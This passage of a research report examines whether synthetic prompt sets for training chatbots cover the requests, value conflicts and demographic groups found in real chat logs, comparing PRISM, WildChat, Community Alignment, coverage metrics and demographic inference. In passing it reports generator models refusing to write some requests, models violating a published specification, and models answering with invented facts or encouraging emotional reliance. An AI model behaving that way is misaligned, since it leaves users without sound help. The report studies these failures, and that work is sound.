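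The tasks may explain the difference. A model playing an airline customer in τ-bench has to keep to a detailed brief over many turns, and Zhou and colleagues think the specialised models followed instructions too poorly to do this. Writing an opening prompt is closer to what UserLM was trained to do. A developer might reasonably use UserLM to write first messages but choose another model to play a customer who wants to change a booking.

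UserLM's realism still depends on whose messages it was trained on. Naous and colleagues prepared a version of WildChat that keeps only English conversations. UserLM was probably trained on this version, in which case its training data included none of WildChat's many prompts in other languages. The English speakers in the data were mostly early users of a free demo, so people who started using chatbots later had little influence on the model.

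A generator that imitated WildChat perfectly would copy its mix of requests. A better score on a WildChat test therefore wouldn't show that a simulator had become more like ChatGPT's current users, let alone like all adults. A developer could instruct UserLM to write as a Tamil-speaking farmer, but the model would have few if any messages from such farmers to imitate, so its output would be a guess based on the label.

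## Which value conflicts go missing

A prompt set can match real use by language, task and demographic group and still contain few value conflicts, the requests in which things people care about pull in different directions. Such requests teach a model what to do when it can't satisfy every value at once. The conflict can arise in different places:

- Inside one request. A woman pastes in the poem she has written for her mother's funeral and asks if it is any good. It isn't, and she wants both candour and comfort.
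- Between the user and other people. A man selling his car asks for an advert that doesn't mention the faulty gearbox.
- Between groups who disagree about the right answer. A couple ask whether his widowed father should move in with them or into a care home.

A developer needs different information about each case. The woman can judge whether an answer struck the right balance. The seller can't speak for the buyer, who never sees the conversation. Ziems and colleagues call people like the buyer indirect stakeholders, and give the example of a patient whose doctor uses a model to take clinical notes. If the patient never types a prompt, he has no weight of his own in the training objective, so his interests count only if whoever judges the responses thinks of him. The couple's rating shows what one couple believes, so a developer who wants to see how families disagree has to ask several of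 them the same question.

Some requests involve more than one of these conflicts. A participant in PRISM wrote, "I need access to an abortion. Does this make me a bad person?" She may want comfort as well as an honest answer, and people disagree deeply about what that answer is.

### What people raise when asked

PRISM contains many value conflicts because its researchers asked participants for them. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Each person first completed a survey about their background and values, and was then supposed to hold two conversations of each type below. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

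| Conversation type | What participants could talk about | Topics it made more common |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Anything | Recipes (360 prompts), travel (207) |
| Values-guided | Something important to them or that represents their values | Job search (448), religion (441) |
| Controversy-guided | Something that divides people in their community, culture or country | Israel–Palestine conflict (320), gender and LGBTQ+ identity (286), abortion (158) |

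The counts combine all three types. To get them, the researchers used software to group the opening prompts by meaning, which produced 22 topics and left about 30% of the prompts ungrouped. They then estimated how a participant's gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion each changed the probability of raising each topic, holding the other characteristics and the conversation type fixed.

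Of 638 estimates for personal characteristics, 73 were statistically significant at the 99% level, compared with about six expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ identity more often than men did. People aged 55 and over asked more about elections and travel than those under 25 did, and less about relationships and finding work. Black participants discussed climate change less than White participants did, and people from almost every region outside the United States asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

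The type of conversation had a more consistent effect, with 37 of its 44 estimates significant. So the instructions people receive strongly affect whether their prompts contain value conflicts, and a diverse group of writers won't necessarily raise many unless asked.

The effects of identity were mostly small. On average, all the characteristics and the conversation type together explained only 3% of the variation in whether a prompt belonged to a given topic, ranging from 0.8% for questions about AI to 11% for relationships. Women, who made up 48% of the participants, wrote 168 of the 286 prompts (59%) on gender and LGBTQ+ identity.

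Groups can differ greatly in how often they raise a topic even when group membership explains little of the variation, because any one topic is rare. Suppose half the participants raise a topic in 1% of their prompts and the other half in 3%. Group membership would explain only about 0.5% of the variation, but a prompt set that left out the second half would contain half as many prompts on that topic.

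The wording of a prompt often doesn't reveal which side its writer is on. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes a cluster of near-identical prompts asking "Does God exist?", written by seven religious and seven non-religious people. Participants who asked the same thing still preferred different responses. A model could easily generate that question, but the prompt would come without the fourteen people and their different reactions.

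Leaving out conflicts can also change which model looks best. Zephyr, a small open model, ranked high in PRISM's controversy-guided conversations but not in its unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

PRISM has clear limits as a record of human conflicts. Its participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They had to be fluent in English, and 99% of the text is in English. Some patterns are hard to attribute because 94% of participants from the Middle East were from Israel, and data collection began less than seven weeks after the Hamas attack of October 2023. A few people pasted in fragments of the instructions as their prompts. The main limit is that PRISM records conflicts that paid participants raised on request, so it can't show how often such conflicts come up when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

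### How conflicts drop out

A search found no study that measured value conflicts in matched human and synthetic prompt sets. Researchers have measured parts of the process, but the total loss is unknown.

The clearest evidence of missing value conflicts comes from models that refuse to write certain requests. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models invent user requests that set one value against another. They aimed for 450,000 requests, three for each of 150,000 pairs of values, and kept more than 410,000, so refusals and incomplete outputs removed at most about 9%. The loss was small overall but concentrated in certain subjects. They report that real biological and chemical risks are underrepresented because safety measures blocked many attempts to generate them.

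The generators also produced mild conflicts. Many first drafts were neutral in tone, such as a request for the model's favourite piece of music, where little depends on the answer. The researchers had to ask for two more versions of each request, in which the user leaned strongly towards one value or the other. If a developer had kept only the first drafts, few of the conflicts would have tested a model.

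In other cases developers tell the generator what to avoid. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to write 1,146 prompts for Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences between responses. They told the model to avoid politics, physical and mental health, hate speech, misinformation, and human and civil rights, among other subjects. By a rough count, that would exclude at least nine of PRISM's 22 topics, which together account for 22% of its opening prompts and include elections, abortion, immigration and race. The share in ordinary use is probably much lower, because PRISM invited participants to discuss controversial topics.

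A company may have good reasons not to show such prompts to thousands of paid annotators. But someone who later trained a model only on the generated prompts would have almost no examples of political disagreement, and might not know that the instruction caused this.

Toxicity filters can remove real requests in the same way, although no one seems to have measured how many value conflicts they remove. PRISM suggests the loss could be small. Its conversations include many arguments about abortion, war and immigration, yet OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 0.06% of its text. The tool may miss a lot of toxic text, but it evidently doesn't flag most controversial text.

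Filters could do more damage in WildChat, where the same tool flagged far more messages, mostly sexual ones. They may mainly remove requests from people who ask about sex, abuse or self-harm for ordinary reasons. One PRISM participant wanted to persuade their family that medically assisted suicide is not a bad thing. A strict self-harm filter might delete that request, even though it involves a family disagreement and a widely disputed moral question.

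### Dilemmas that are too neat

Generated requests can include value conflicts but present them differently than real chatbot users do. In one request that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated, a user wants a paragraph saying that moving a company's systems to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. The user is about to present it to the board and adds, "Don't include any caveats or complexities". The task is ordinary, but the user's instruction makes the conflict explicit. A real manager might paste in a slide and ask for something punchier, so the model would have to infer that the board could be misled.

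The same is probably true of emotional conversations, which nearly always also contained a request in the four-country study. A generator prompted to write a moral dilemma is more likely to produce two clear options and a question about which to choose.

Even researchers who use real dilemmas tend to simplify them. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier tests for relying on GPT-written scenarios built from templates, and instead uses 5,728 posts from four Reddit advice forums. But its dataset reduces each post to a description, two options, and the benefits and drawbacks of each. People who post on an advice forum also already know that they face a dilemma, while someone who asks an AI to improve a slide may not notice that the request involves one.

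The value conflicts in these posts vary between communities. GPT-4o labelled the main value behind each option, and human checkers accepted 92% of a sample of 800 labels. In career advice, security often clashed with growth and self-actualisation. In the women's, men's and friendship forums, it clashed more with respect, connection and commitment. The women's forum had the densest network of conflicting values, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more complex conflicts. But it also supplied 3,095 of the posts, compared with 389 from the men's forum, and a larger sample has more chances to include unusual pairs of values.

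### One model's idea of controversy

When a single model writes all the dilemmas, they reflect the model's idea of what people argue about instead of people's own. PRISM participants raised Bolivia's access to the sea, a coal blockade in the Australian city of Newcastle and Australia's referendum on an Indigenous "Voice" to parliament. One asked whether pisco, a type of brandy, is Chilean or Peruvian. Chile and Peru have argued about this for decades, though it looks like trivia to most outsiders.

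A current model could write about any of these conflicts if a developer asked for it by name, but knowing which ones to ask for is harder. A developer in California who requests "1,000 controversial questions" may get many about gun control but few about whether pisco is Peruvian or Chilean.

Models may also favour a narrow range of values when they invent dilemmas. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares how people and models explain their judgements of 1,618 real dilemmas from an advice forum. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values models mentioned, but 35.2% of those people mentioned. This evidence is indirect because the study measured judgements, not prompts.

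Using several generators helps somewhat. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues noticed that different models favoured different topics and styles, so they split the work about equally among Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. But all three models come from two American companies, and the Newcastle blockade might be missing from all their lists.

Human-written sources can be narrow too. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses 185 dilemmas extracted from old books, more of them from *Les Misérables* than from any other work. Compassion is the value that most often competes with another in them. Victor Hugo's plots are a poor guide to how often people today ask about elderly parents or used cars.

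### What generated trade-offs can cover

The best argument for synthetic value conflicts is that real logs contain too few examples of rare ones. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wanted to stress-test model specifications, developers' documents on how their models should behave. They started by randomly pairing 3,307 values that Anthropic's researchers had identified in Claude's real conversations.

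On average, each value appeared in about 91 of the 150,000 pairs, so a value that Claude had rarely expressed, such as filial piety, was paired with another value about as often as helpfulness was. In a log, two rare values hardly ever appear in the same conversation. If each appears in 0.04% of conversations, independently of the other, a log of 300,000 conversations would contain an average of about 0.05 conversations with both, and most logs of that size would contain none.

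The generated requests also helped reveal possible violations of OpenAI's published specification. Twelve models answered them, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. The researchers then looked for requests on which the answers diverged, and used three models to check OpenAI's answers against the specification. On the requests where five OpenAI models disagreed most, the checkers judged that all five answers violated the specification in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% on the requests where the five models disagreed least.

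Some of these failures came from contradictions in the specification. For example, it requires models to assume the best about a user's intentions but also to withhold certain risky information, and both rules apply to a researcher with a legitimate but alarming question. The three checkers agreed only about 70% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain, but finding such cases through ordinary logs would have been slow.

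Pairing values at random produces many conflicts but doesn't measure how common each one is. The 150,000 pairs are less than 3% of the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs, and many of the rest would make little sense as requests. A developer who trained on this set unchanged would give a conflict between two obscure values about as much weight as one between honesty and kindness, which people face every week.

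### Whose values are in conflict

The list of 3,307 values is also limited because it describes how Claude behaves. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. Claude then extracted the values expressed in the model's responses and, separately, those that users stated. The table compares the categories with those in the other studies.

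| Study | Whose values | Main categories |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Claude's, with users' values listed separately | Practical, epistemic (about knowledge), social, protective, personal |
| Zhang, Sleight and colleagues | Claude's, from the same list, in random pairs | 26 groups, such as emotional depth and business effectiveness |
| Chen and colleagues | People seeking advice, as GPT-4o inferred them | Growth, security, achievement, connection |
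| Zhang, Milli and colleagues | Survey respondents, from the answers they chose | Traditional or secular, survival or self-expression |

More than half of the values that Claude expressed were practical or epistemic. The most common were helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, as one would expect from an assistant. Users' values were spread more evenly, and the most common, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8% of conversations. Huang and colleagues found 2,483 user values, and a stress test could have started from those instead of Claude's.

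The human list also has gaps, because the researchers recorded only values that users stated outright. They give the example of someone choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground for a family reunion, who says that everyone should come and that the reunion should strengthen family bonds. The method would record "family bonds" but not a concern for relatives with less money, even if the user had mentioned the difference in price, so half of the conflict would be missing from the data. To protect privacy, the researchers also removed anything that appeared in only one or a few conversations, which would hide the rarest conflicts.

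The study gives a rough idea of how often conflicts become visible in real use. Claude redirected users towards a different perspective in 6.6% of the subjective conversations, often when they asked about relationships or their own wellbeing. It resisted their values in another 5.4%, usually most strongly when they asked for harmful or explicit content. Together, these are 12% of the subjective conversations, or about 5% of the original sample. The figures include only cases in which Claude pushed back. If it wrote the car advert without mentioning the gearbox, the conflict with the buyer would not be counted.

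Community Alignment shows that people disagree even about prompts that contain no obvious conflict. Before building the dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom". Participants chose between responses that reflected different values. Some responses stressed tradition, for example, while others stressed reason and social change.

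Opinions varied widely within every country but differed little between countries. A developer who balanced prompts by nationality could still miss much of the disagreement. The researchers also gave the same prompts to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, a range that covered only 41% of the human participants' scores.

Looking for disagreement between models can miss value conflicts. The researchers give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would find that intrusive. If every model gives a secular answer, a filter that keeps only requests that models answer differently would discard this one. Nobody has measured how many such requests the stress test missed, but its method for selecting difficult cases could favour conflicts that models can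 already detect.

The final Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and two thirds are in languages other than English. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes their disagreements visible. But recruitment was uneven. In India 69% of the annotators were men, and people over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software.

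Annotators also wrote their own prompts, after being invited to talk about work, religion, family, politics or anything else that represented their values. The dataset therefore contains both human and synthetic prompts, and a researcher could label both for value conflicts. The results would be hard to interpret because the annotators were free to raise politics, while the generator was instructed to avoid it. For a fair comparison, both would need the same instructions, perhaps the three that PRISM used.

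## How to measure which requests are missing

A developer can count how many prompts of each kind a training set contains, but only a comparison with real requests shows whether a kind is missing. An audit has six steps:

1. Choose the reference population, such as ChatGPT's current users or all adults in the countries where the model will be available.
2. Sample that population's requests, recording which ones came from the same person.
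3. Label every prompt in both sets by task, language, style and value conflict.
4. Attach group information, such as age, gender and country.
5. Compare each category's share in the two sets.
6. Report how uncertain the results are.

Sampling is hardest when the reference population includes people who don't use the product yet. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* describes researchers who were building a chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw and had no user logs. They asked students which questions they had recently needed answered, and collected 322 questions from 89 students. Two people who knew the faculty's website sorted these questions by the student's goal. They fixed the list of categories before applying it to 1,851 questions that a Google tool had generated from the faculty's documents.

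### Coverage ratio, total variation and MAUVE

Write $P(c)$ for the share of the reference population's requests that fall in category $c$, and $Q(c)$ for that category's share of the training prompts. A category can be a kind of request or a group of people. The coverage ratio is

$$\text{coverage ratio}(c)=\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the category has its proportional share, and 0 means it is absent. The table shows the ratio for four categories in the Warsaw study, treating the generated questions as if they were a training set.

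| Category | Students' questions | Generated questions | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | 27.0% | 8.3% | 0.31 |
| Academic calendar | 7.5% | 0% | 0 |
| Internships | 2.2% | 9.7% | 4.4 |
| Thesis procedures | 1.2% | 6.3% | 5.3 |

Generating more questions would probably not have filled the gap. Random samples of only 165 generated questions covered 93% of the categories found in the full generated set. Larger samples drew on more documents but added almost no new kinds of need.

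Total variation distance combines the differences across all categories into one number:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_c |Q(c)-P(c)|$$

The total variation distance between two sets of prompts is 0 when their category shares are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. A value of 0.2 means that 20% of the prompts in one set would have to change category for the two sets to match.

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, introduced a score that doesn't need labelled categories. Software groups similar texts into clusters, and $P$ and $Q$ are then the shares of real and generated texts in each cluster. Comparing them directly with the Kullback–Leibler divergence can fail, because the divergence becomes infinite if people write something that the generator never does. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each collection with a mixture of the two, $R_\lambda=\lambda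 P+(1-\lambda)Q$. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the points

$$\left(e^{-s\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-s\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\right)$$

trace a curve, where $s$ is a positive scaling constant. The first coordinate falls as the generator invents more, and the second falls as it misses more. MAUVE is the area under the curve, and it equals 1 only when $P$ and $Q$ are identical.

*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) explains that too few clusters can make two collections seem more similar than they are, while small samples can make them seem more different. A developer can calibrate the MAUVE score by first comparing two random halves of the real requests. Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on web pages, news and stories, so its behaviour on short prompts is less certain.

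### A loss that barely changes the overall scores

Suppose a developer replaces 10,000 human-sourced prompts with 10,000 synthetic ones. One category, perhaps questions about appealing against a refused visa, falls from 100 prompts to 2. The other categories grow in proportion to fill the space, from 9,900 prompts to 9,998. The category's share drops by 0.0098 and the rest gain 0.0098 between them, so the total variation distance is

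$$\tfrac12(0.0098+0.0098)=0.0098$$

| Measure | Result | If nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage ratio for visa appeals | 0.02 | 1 |
| Total variation distance | 0.0098 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0044 bits | 0 |
| MAUVE, with $s=5$ | Above 0.99 | 1 |

The MAUVE figure assumes that the clusters match the categories exactly. If the software grouped visa appeals with other legal questions, the score would be even closer to 1.

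The training set has lost 98% of the requests about visa appeals, yet all three overall scores are close to those of a perfect match. These scores measure how many prompts changed category, and very few did. If another category shrank from 50% of the set to 49.02%, the total variation distance would also be 0.0098, but hardly anyone would be worse off. The Jensen–Shannon divergences that researchers use for simulated users have the same weakness.

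A developer should report the lowest coverage ratios along with any overall score. The largest difference in percentage points is not enough, because a group that makes up 1% of requests can never lose more than one percentage point.

### The choice of reference population

The Korean edition of Nemotron-Personas, NVIDIA's collection of invented people, shows how much the choice of reference matters. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared its million records with official statistics across 204 combinations of sex, age group and province. Only the reference changed between comparisons. Raking, in the last column, is a way of reweighting the personas.

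| Reference population, aged 19 and over | Total variation | After raking |
|---|---|---|
| Registered residents, April 2026 | 0.0181 | 0.0073 |
| Registered residents, January 2025 | 0.0075 | 0.0068 |
| Census, everyone living in Korea, 2024 | 0.0142 | Not reported |
| Census, Korean nationals living in Korea, 2024 | 0.0056 | 0.0054 |

Total variation is also an upper limit on the error for any group made up of these combinations. That limit is 1.81 percentage points when the personas are compared with the first reference and 0.56 points when they are compared with the last. Even a million people drawn at random from the official distribution would differ from it by about 0.51 points on average, so 0.56 points is close to a perfect match.

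The population also changed. People aged 70 and over make up 15.17% of the personas. Their share of registered residents rose from 15.20% in January 2025 to 16.30% in April 2026, so their coverage ratio fell from 1.00 to 0.93 without any change to the dataset. Someone who saw only the later ratio might conclude that the generator had underrepresented old people.

A group can be counted as missing only if the reference population includes it. The reference population that most closely matches the personas excludes about 1.9 million adult foreign residents, so a set of personas with no foreigners could match it perfectly. Even comparing the personas with the census of everyone living in Korea wouldn't show this absence directly, because the comparison didn't include nationality.

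Song and Hong also reweighted the existing personas. One method, raking, adjusts the weights to match the official totals for sex, then age, then province, and repeats until all three match. Some error remains because combinations such as young women in a particular province can still have the wrong share. A more exact method gives each of the 204 combinations its own weight, equal to its official share divided by its share of the dataset. This necessarily reduces the distance to zero, and the weights for April 2026 were mild, from 0.874 to 1.235.

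The exact method requires at least one persona in every combination. All 204 combinations met this requirement, but when the researchers used single years of age, 25 combinations were empty. In the earlier example, the two remaining prompts about visa appeals would each need a weight of 50, which would restore the category's share but not the variety of the 98 lost requests.

Measured coverage also depends on which chat log is the reference. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people active on ten days or fewer, travel made up 3.2% of conversations on Copilot and 0.6% on WildChat, while programming made up 5.1% on Copilot and 14.5% on WildChat. A synthetic set with 1.2% travel prompts would have a coverage ratio of 2 against WildChat and 0.38 against Copilot. Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because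 the data covers only an English-language interface in 2024, and people may ask a search engine's chatbot about travel more than they would ask other chatbots.

Overall, WildChat's mix of tasks and subjects was closest to that of Copilot's most active users. WildChat also contains a lot of automated traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson found large spikes in the later data from prompts that repeated the same template, often for translation or for finding names in text. An auditor has to decide whether such traffic counts as people's requests before using WildChat as a reference.

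### Diversity and representativeness

A prompt set can become more diverse and less representative at the same time. Suppose that 90% of people ask about one subject and 10% about another, and let the distance between two prompts be 0 if they share a subject and 1 if they don't. The average distance in a representative set is then $2\times0.9\times0.1=0.18$. Splitting the set equally between the subjects raises the average to 0.5, the maximum possible, but the majority's coverage ratio drops to 0.56 and the minority's rises to 5.

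*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* compared real and invented users using a similar average distance, calculated from the attributes in each user's conversations. Randomly picked WildChat users scored 0.656, within the range of three synthetic datasets, which scored 0.649, 0.689 and 0.706. Filtering the log and deliberately selecting 5,000 varied users raised the score to 0.737.

The selected users are useful for testing a system on unusual people, but the random sample would be the better reference for reproducing the log. The scores are also uncertain because the attributes contain mistakes. Human annotators questioned or rejected an additional 22% of the attributes taken from real conversations compared with synthetic ones. A common error was to treat a single request as a lasting trait, such as deciding that someone "is learning French" because they once asked for a translation.

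### Choosing the labels

An auditor can fix a list of categories in advance or discover them from the prompts. A fixed list makes it easier to compare datasets, but it can hide local uses, as OpenAI's categories did in the four-country study. Discovered categories can reveal those uses, but not if they come from the synthetic set. Any kind of request missing from that set will have no category, so the audit can't detect its absence. The Warsaw researchers avoided this problem by starting with the students' questions.

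Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, combined both approaches. They compared real questions about the climate, mostly from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and a French climate chatbot, with test questions that models had written from textbooks. Each question got three kinds of label:

- Topic, such as energy transition. A model suggested topics for each text and merged those that overlapped, and the researchers refined the result into 25 topics.
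- Intent, such as looking up a fact or asking for advice, from a fixed list.
- Form, such as a short paragraph or a list of items, also from a fixed list.

The generated questions were much narrower. The share about basic atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher than among real questions, while almost none were about climate policy or energy transition. About 60% asked for a fact, roughly 40 percentage points more than among real questions. Real users more often wanted advice or help with writing.

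Because the researchers labeled topic, intent and form separately, they could check whether topic explained the other differences. When they looked only at questions about atmospheric science, the gaps in intent and form remained. A developer who corrected only the topics would still have had too many fact questions. The researchers labeled test questions, but the same labels would work for training prompts.

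Liu and colleagues compared datasets using cosine similarity, an overall score where 1 means identical proportions. The three real sources scored 0.94 to 0.98 against each other on topics, which is good evidence that their main topics agree but weaker evidence about rare ones. With 25 topics, if one topic's share fell from 1% to 0.02% and the other 24 were equal in size, the score would still be about 0.999.

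Labelling errors can also hide a loss. If a classifier recognises a fraction $r$ of the prompts in a category and wrongly adds a fraction $f$ of all the others, a true share $p$ appears as

$$m=rp+f(1-p)$$

Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of prompts about visa appeals and mislabels 0.5% of other prompts as visa appeals. It would then label about 140 prompts as visa appeals in the original set and 52 in the synthetic one, and nearly all of those 52 would be mistakes. The coverage ratio would appear to be 0.37 when it is really 0.02. Checking by hand the prompts the classifier assigns to a rare category would expose most of this error.

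Labels that are harder to judge need more checking. Hicke and Tomlinson based their labels for intent and subject on earlier instructions, for which GPT-4 had agreed moderately well with people. But when two people judged whether a conversation had completed the user's task, they agreed in only 62% of cases. Judging value conflicts is probably more like judging task completion. Ma and colleagues reused OpenAI's labelling instructions without a new human check, and caution that their Australian and global data also differ in how conversations were sampled. A difference between two published studies may therefore come from their methods rather than their users.

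### When nobody recorded who sent a prompt

Asking people is the most direct way to learn their age or gender. For its public statistics on ChatGPT, OpenAI uses the ages that users report and leaves out those who don't give one. It infers gender from first names, using only those that belong to one gender more than 95% of the time, and omits a country from its gender comparison when it can't classify the names of at least half the active users there. Location is easier to record, but it shows only where a connection seems to come from, so a Pakistani nurse in Dubai would count towards the United Arab Emirates.

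A synthetic prompt has no sender to ask about. An auditor can instead estimate whose requests the prompts resemble, using how often each group asks about each topic in the reference population:

$$\hat Q(g)=\sum_c Q(c)\,P(g\mid c)$$

Here $P(g\mid c)$ is group $g$'s share of real requests in category $c$. Suppose women send 60% of health requests and 30% of coding requests, and real use is split equally between the two. Women then send 45% of all requests. If a synthetic set has 10% health prompts and 90% coding prompts, women's estimated share is 33%, which gives a coverage ratio of 33/45, or 0.73. This estimate assumes that the synthetic health prompts reflect what women and men ask in the same proportions as real requests, so it would still be 33% if the generator wrote only about men's health.

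OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) provides such figures for age and name-based gender, updated to September 2026. They come from about 100,000 messages a month and exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. To protect individuals, OpenAI (2026) publishes figures only for sufficiently large groups and adds random noise. It also combines rare work activities under "Other". These protections are sensible, but they remove some of the small groups that an audit most needs to find.

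The remaining option is to have a model infer users' demographics from their messages. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this on ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated along with their demographic details. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, religion or similar facts, then had Llama 3.3 70B infer the donors' demographics from the remaining messages. The model achieved an F1 score of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

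| Group | People | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 45 and over | 59 | 0% |

The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to take technical questions as a sign that the user was male or Western, and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. Women made up 34% of the group, but based on the published error rates, the model would have estimated about 22%. An audit that relied on its guesses would undercount the women whose requests don't fit the stereotype.

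Labelling both prompt sets with the same model might not cancel out the error, because synthetic women may be easier to recognise if a generator writes them as stereotypes. Suppose the share of women's prompts in a synthetic set is half the real share, but the model recognises 90% of them, compared with 50% in the real set. If it mislabels men at the same rate in both sets, the measured coverage ratio would be about 0.98, although the true ratio is 0.5.

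With a smaller group of people who have reported their own gender, an auditor can measure the error rates and solve the earlier equation for the true share:

$$p=\frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

This works for real logs if the smaller group resembles everyone else. Synthetic prompts have no real senders, so the error can't be measured. Guesses about senders would also be less reliable for datasets of single prompts, since each person in this study had sent more than ten messages. Among people whose country the model identified reliably, the first 5% of their message history was enough for half of them. For age, it took the first 70% to reach half.

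An audit like this poses a considerable privacy risk because it would create new records of people's likely gender, age and nationality. They may have agreed to share their logs because their names and personal details had been removed. About a third of the messages in the full donated collection contained personal information, so a leak could connect those guesses to health problems or debts. Zaman and Garimella recommend agreements that forbid anyone using such data to profile the people in it, which might rule out this kind of audit. Asking a few thousand willing users for their details would usually be better than guessing those of a million.

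### How uncertain the results are

Measuring rare categories requires large samples. If an auditor finds no requests of a certain type among 1,000 prompts, that type's true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In the Warsaw study, the coverage ratio of 5.3 for thesis procedures rests on only about four students' questions. If the questions are independent, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 13.

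The 322 prompts weren't independent, because only 89 students wrote them. One student worried about a thesis could have written several of the four. To allow for this, an auditor can repeatedly draw a random sample of people instead of prompts, recalculate the ratio each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

That requires knowing which prompts came from the same person. *RAW* (2026), which uses both large public logs, notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M was released without user identifiers or timestamps, so this correction is impossible. WildChat includes a coded version of each IP address, which is an imperfect substitute. Hicke and Tomlinson removed only 3,099 addresses that were probably shared, but those addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations.

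Checking many categories creates false alarms. If an auditor tests 200 categories that are all proportionally represented, about ten will fall outside their 95% ranges by chance. A second sample can show which of the apparent losses are real.

### What OpenAI's test of WildChat establishes

If WildChat represented current use well, outside researchers could use it as a reference without access to a company's private logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a narrower version of this idea at OpenAI. They had five recent OpenAI models write new final responses for about 100,000 WildChat conversations. Another model checked these responses for 19 kinds of failure, including invented facts, sexual content and encouraging emotional reliance. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the rate of each failure with its rate in ChatGPT's real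 traffic.

The predictions from WildChat were useful but rough. For the three newest models, they were off by a factor of about 3 on average. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and the predictions also gave some indication of which models were more prone to a particular failure. Errors were about 37 times larger for failures involving tool use or long tasks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a smaller error factor, 1.75, for recent private data.

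This is good evidence that old public conversations can help outsiders find common chatbot failures. It reveals little about whether WildChat represents different groups of people, because an overall failure rate is an average:

$$F=\sum_g P(g)\,f_g$$

Here $f_g$ is how often the model fails group $g$. Suppose a group sends 1% of requests and the model fails it 5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for everyone else. The true overall failure rate is 0.545%. The prediction from a log that left the group out would be 0.5%, which is wrong by a factor of only 1.09. That would be an excellent result on this test, even though the log contains no requests from the people the model fails ten times as often.

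The test also checks only 19 categories of failure, and none covers responses that assume the wrong country's laws or holidays, a likely problem for people whose requests are missing. OpenAI could test coverage more directly by comparing failure rates by country, since both WildChat and its own data record where users are.

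## Whether the missing prompts make models worse for the people left out

A low coverage ratio may not make a model worse for a group, since other people's prompts can teach the model much of what the group needs. To test this, researchers would have to train matched models on human and synthetic prompts and ask each group which model serves it better. Nobody appears to have published that experiment, but several studies test parts of it.

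### Human prompts against Magpie

Ma and colleagues ran the closest test so far, comparing opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M with synthetic prompts from Magpie. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of each, and the table shows the scores on MT-Bench, a test of 80 multi-turn conversations.

| Examples | Who wrote the responses | Human prompts | Synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | Llama 3.1 405B for both | 6.20 | 5.61 |
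| 200,000 | Gemma 2 27B for both | 6.50 | 5.82 |
| 300,000 | Llama 3.1 405B for human prompts, 70B for synthetic | 6.54 | 6.40 |

Keeping only the best-rated human-prompt examples could inflate the human-prompt results, but this probably mattered little in the second row. The full set of 454,000 Gemma examples scored 6.40, only slightly below the best 200,000. It could matter more in the first row, where only about the top ninth of examples were kept.

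Two other base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also scored higher with human prompts than with synthetic ones, but OLMo 2 13B scored lower (6.49 against 6.85). The human set contained only single exchanges, while the Magpie set had longer conversations. With human prompts, OLMo did better on the first question of each test conversation (7.50 against 7.16) but much worse on the follow-up (5.39 against 6.50). Its lower overall score may therefore have more to do with missing follow-up messages than with who wrote the prompts.

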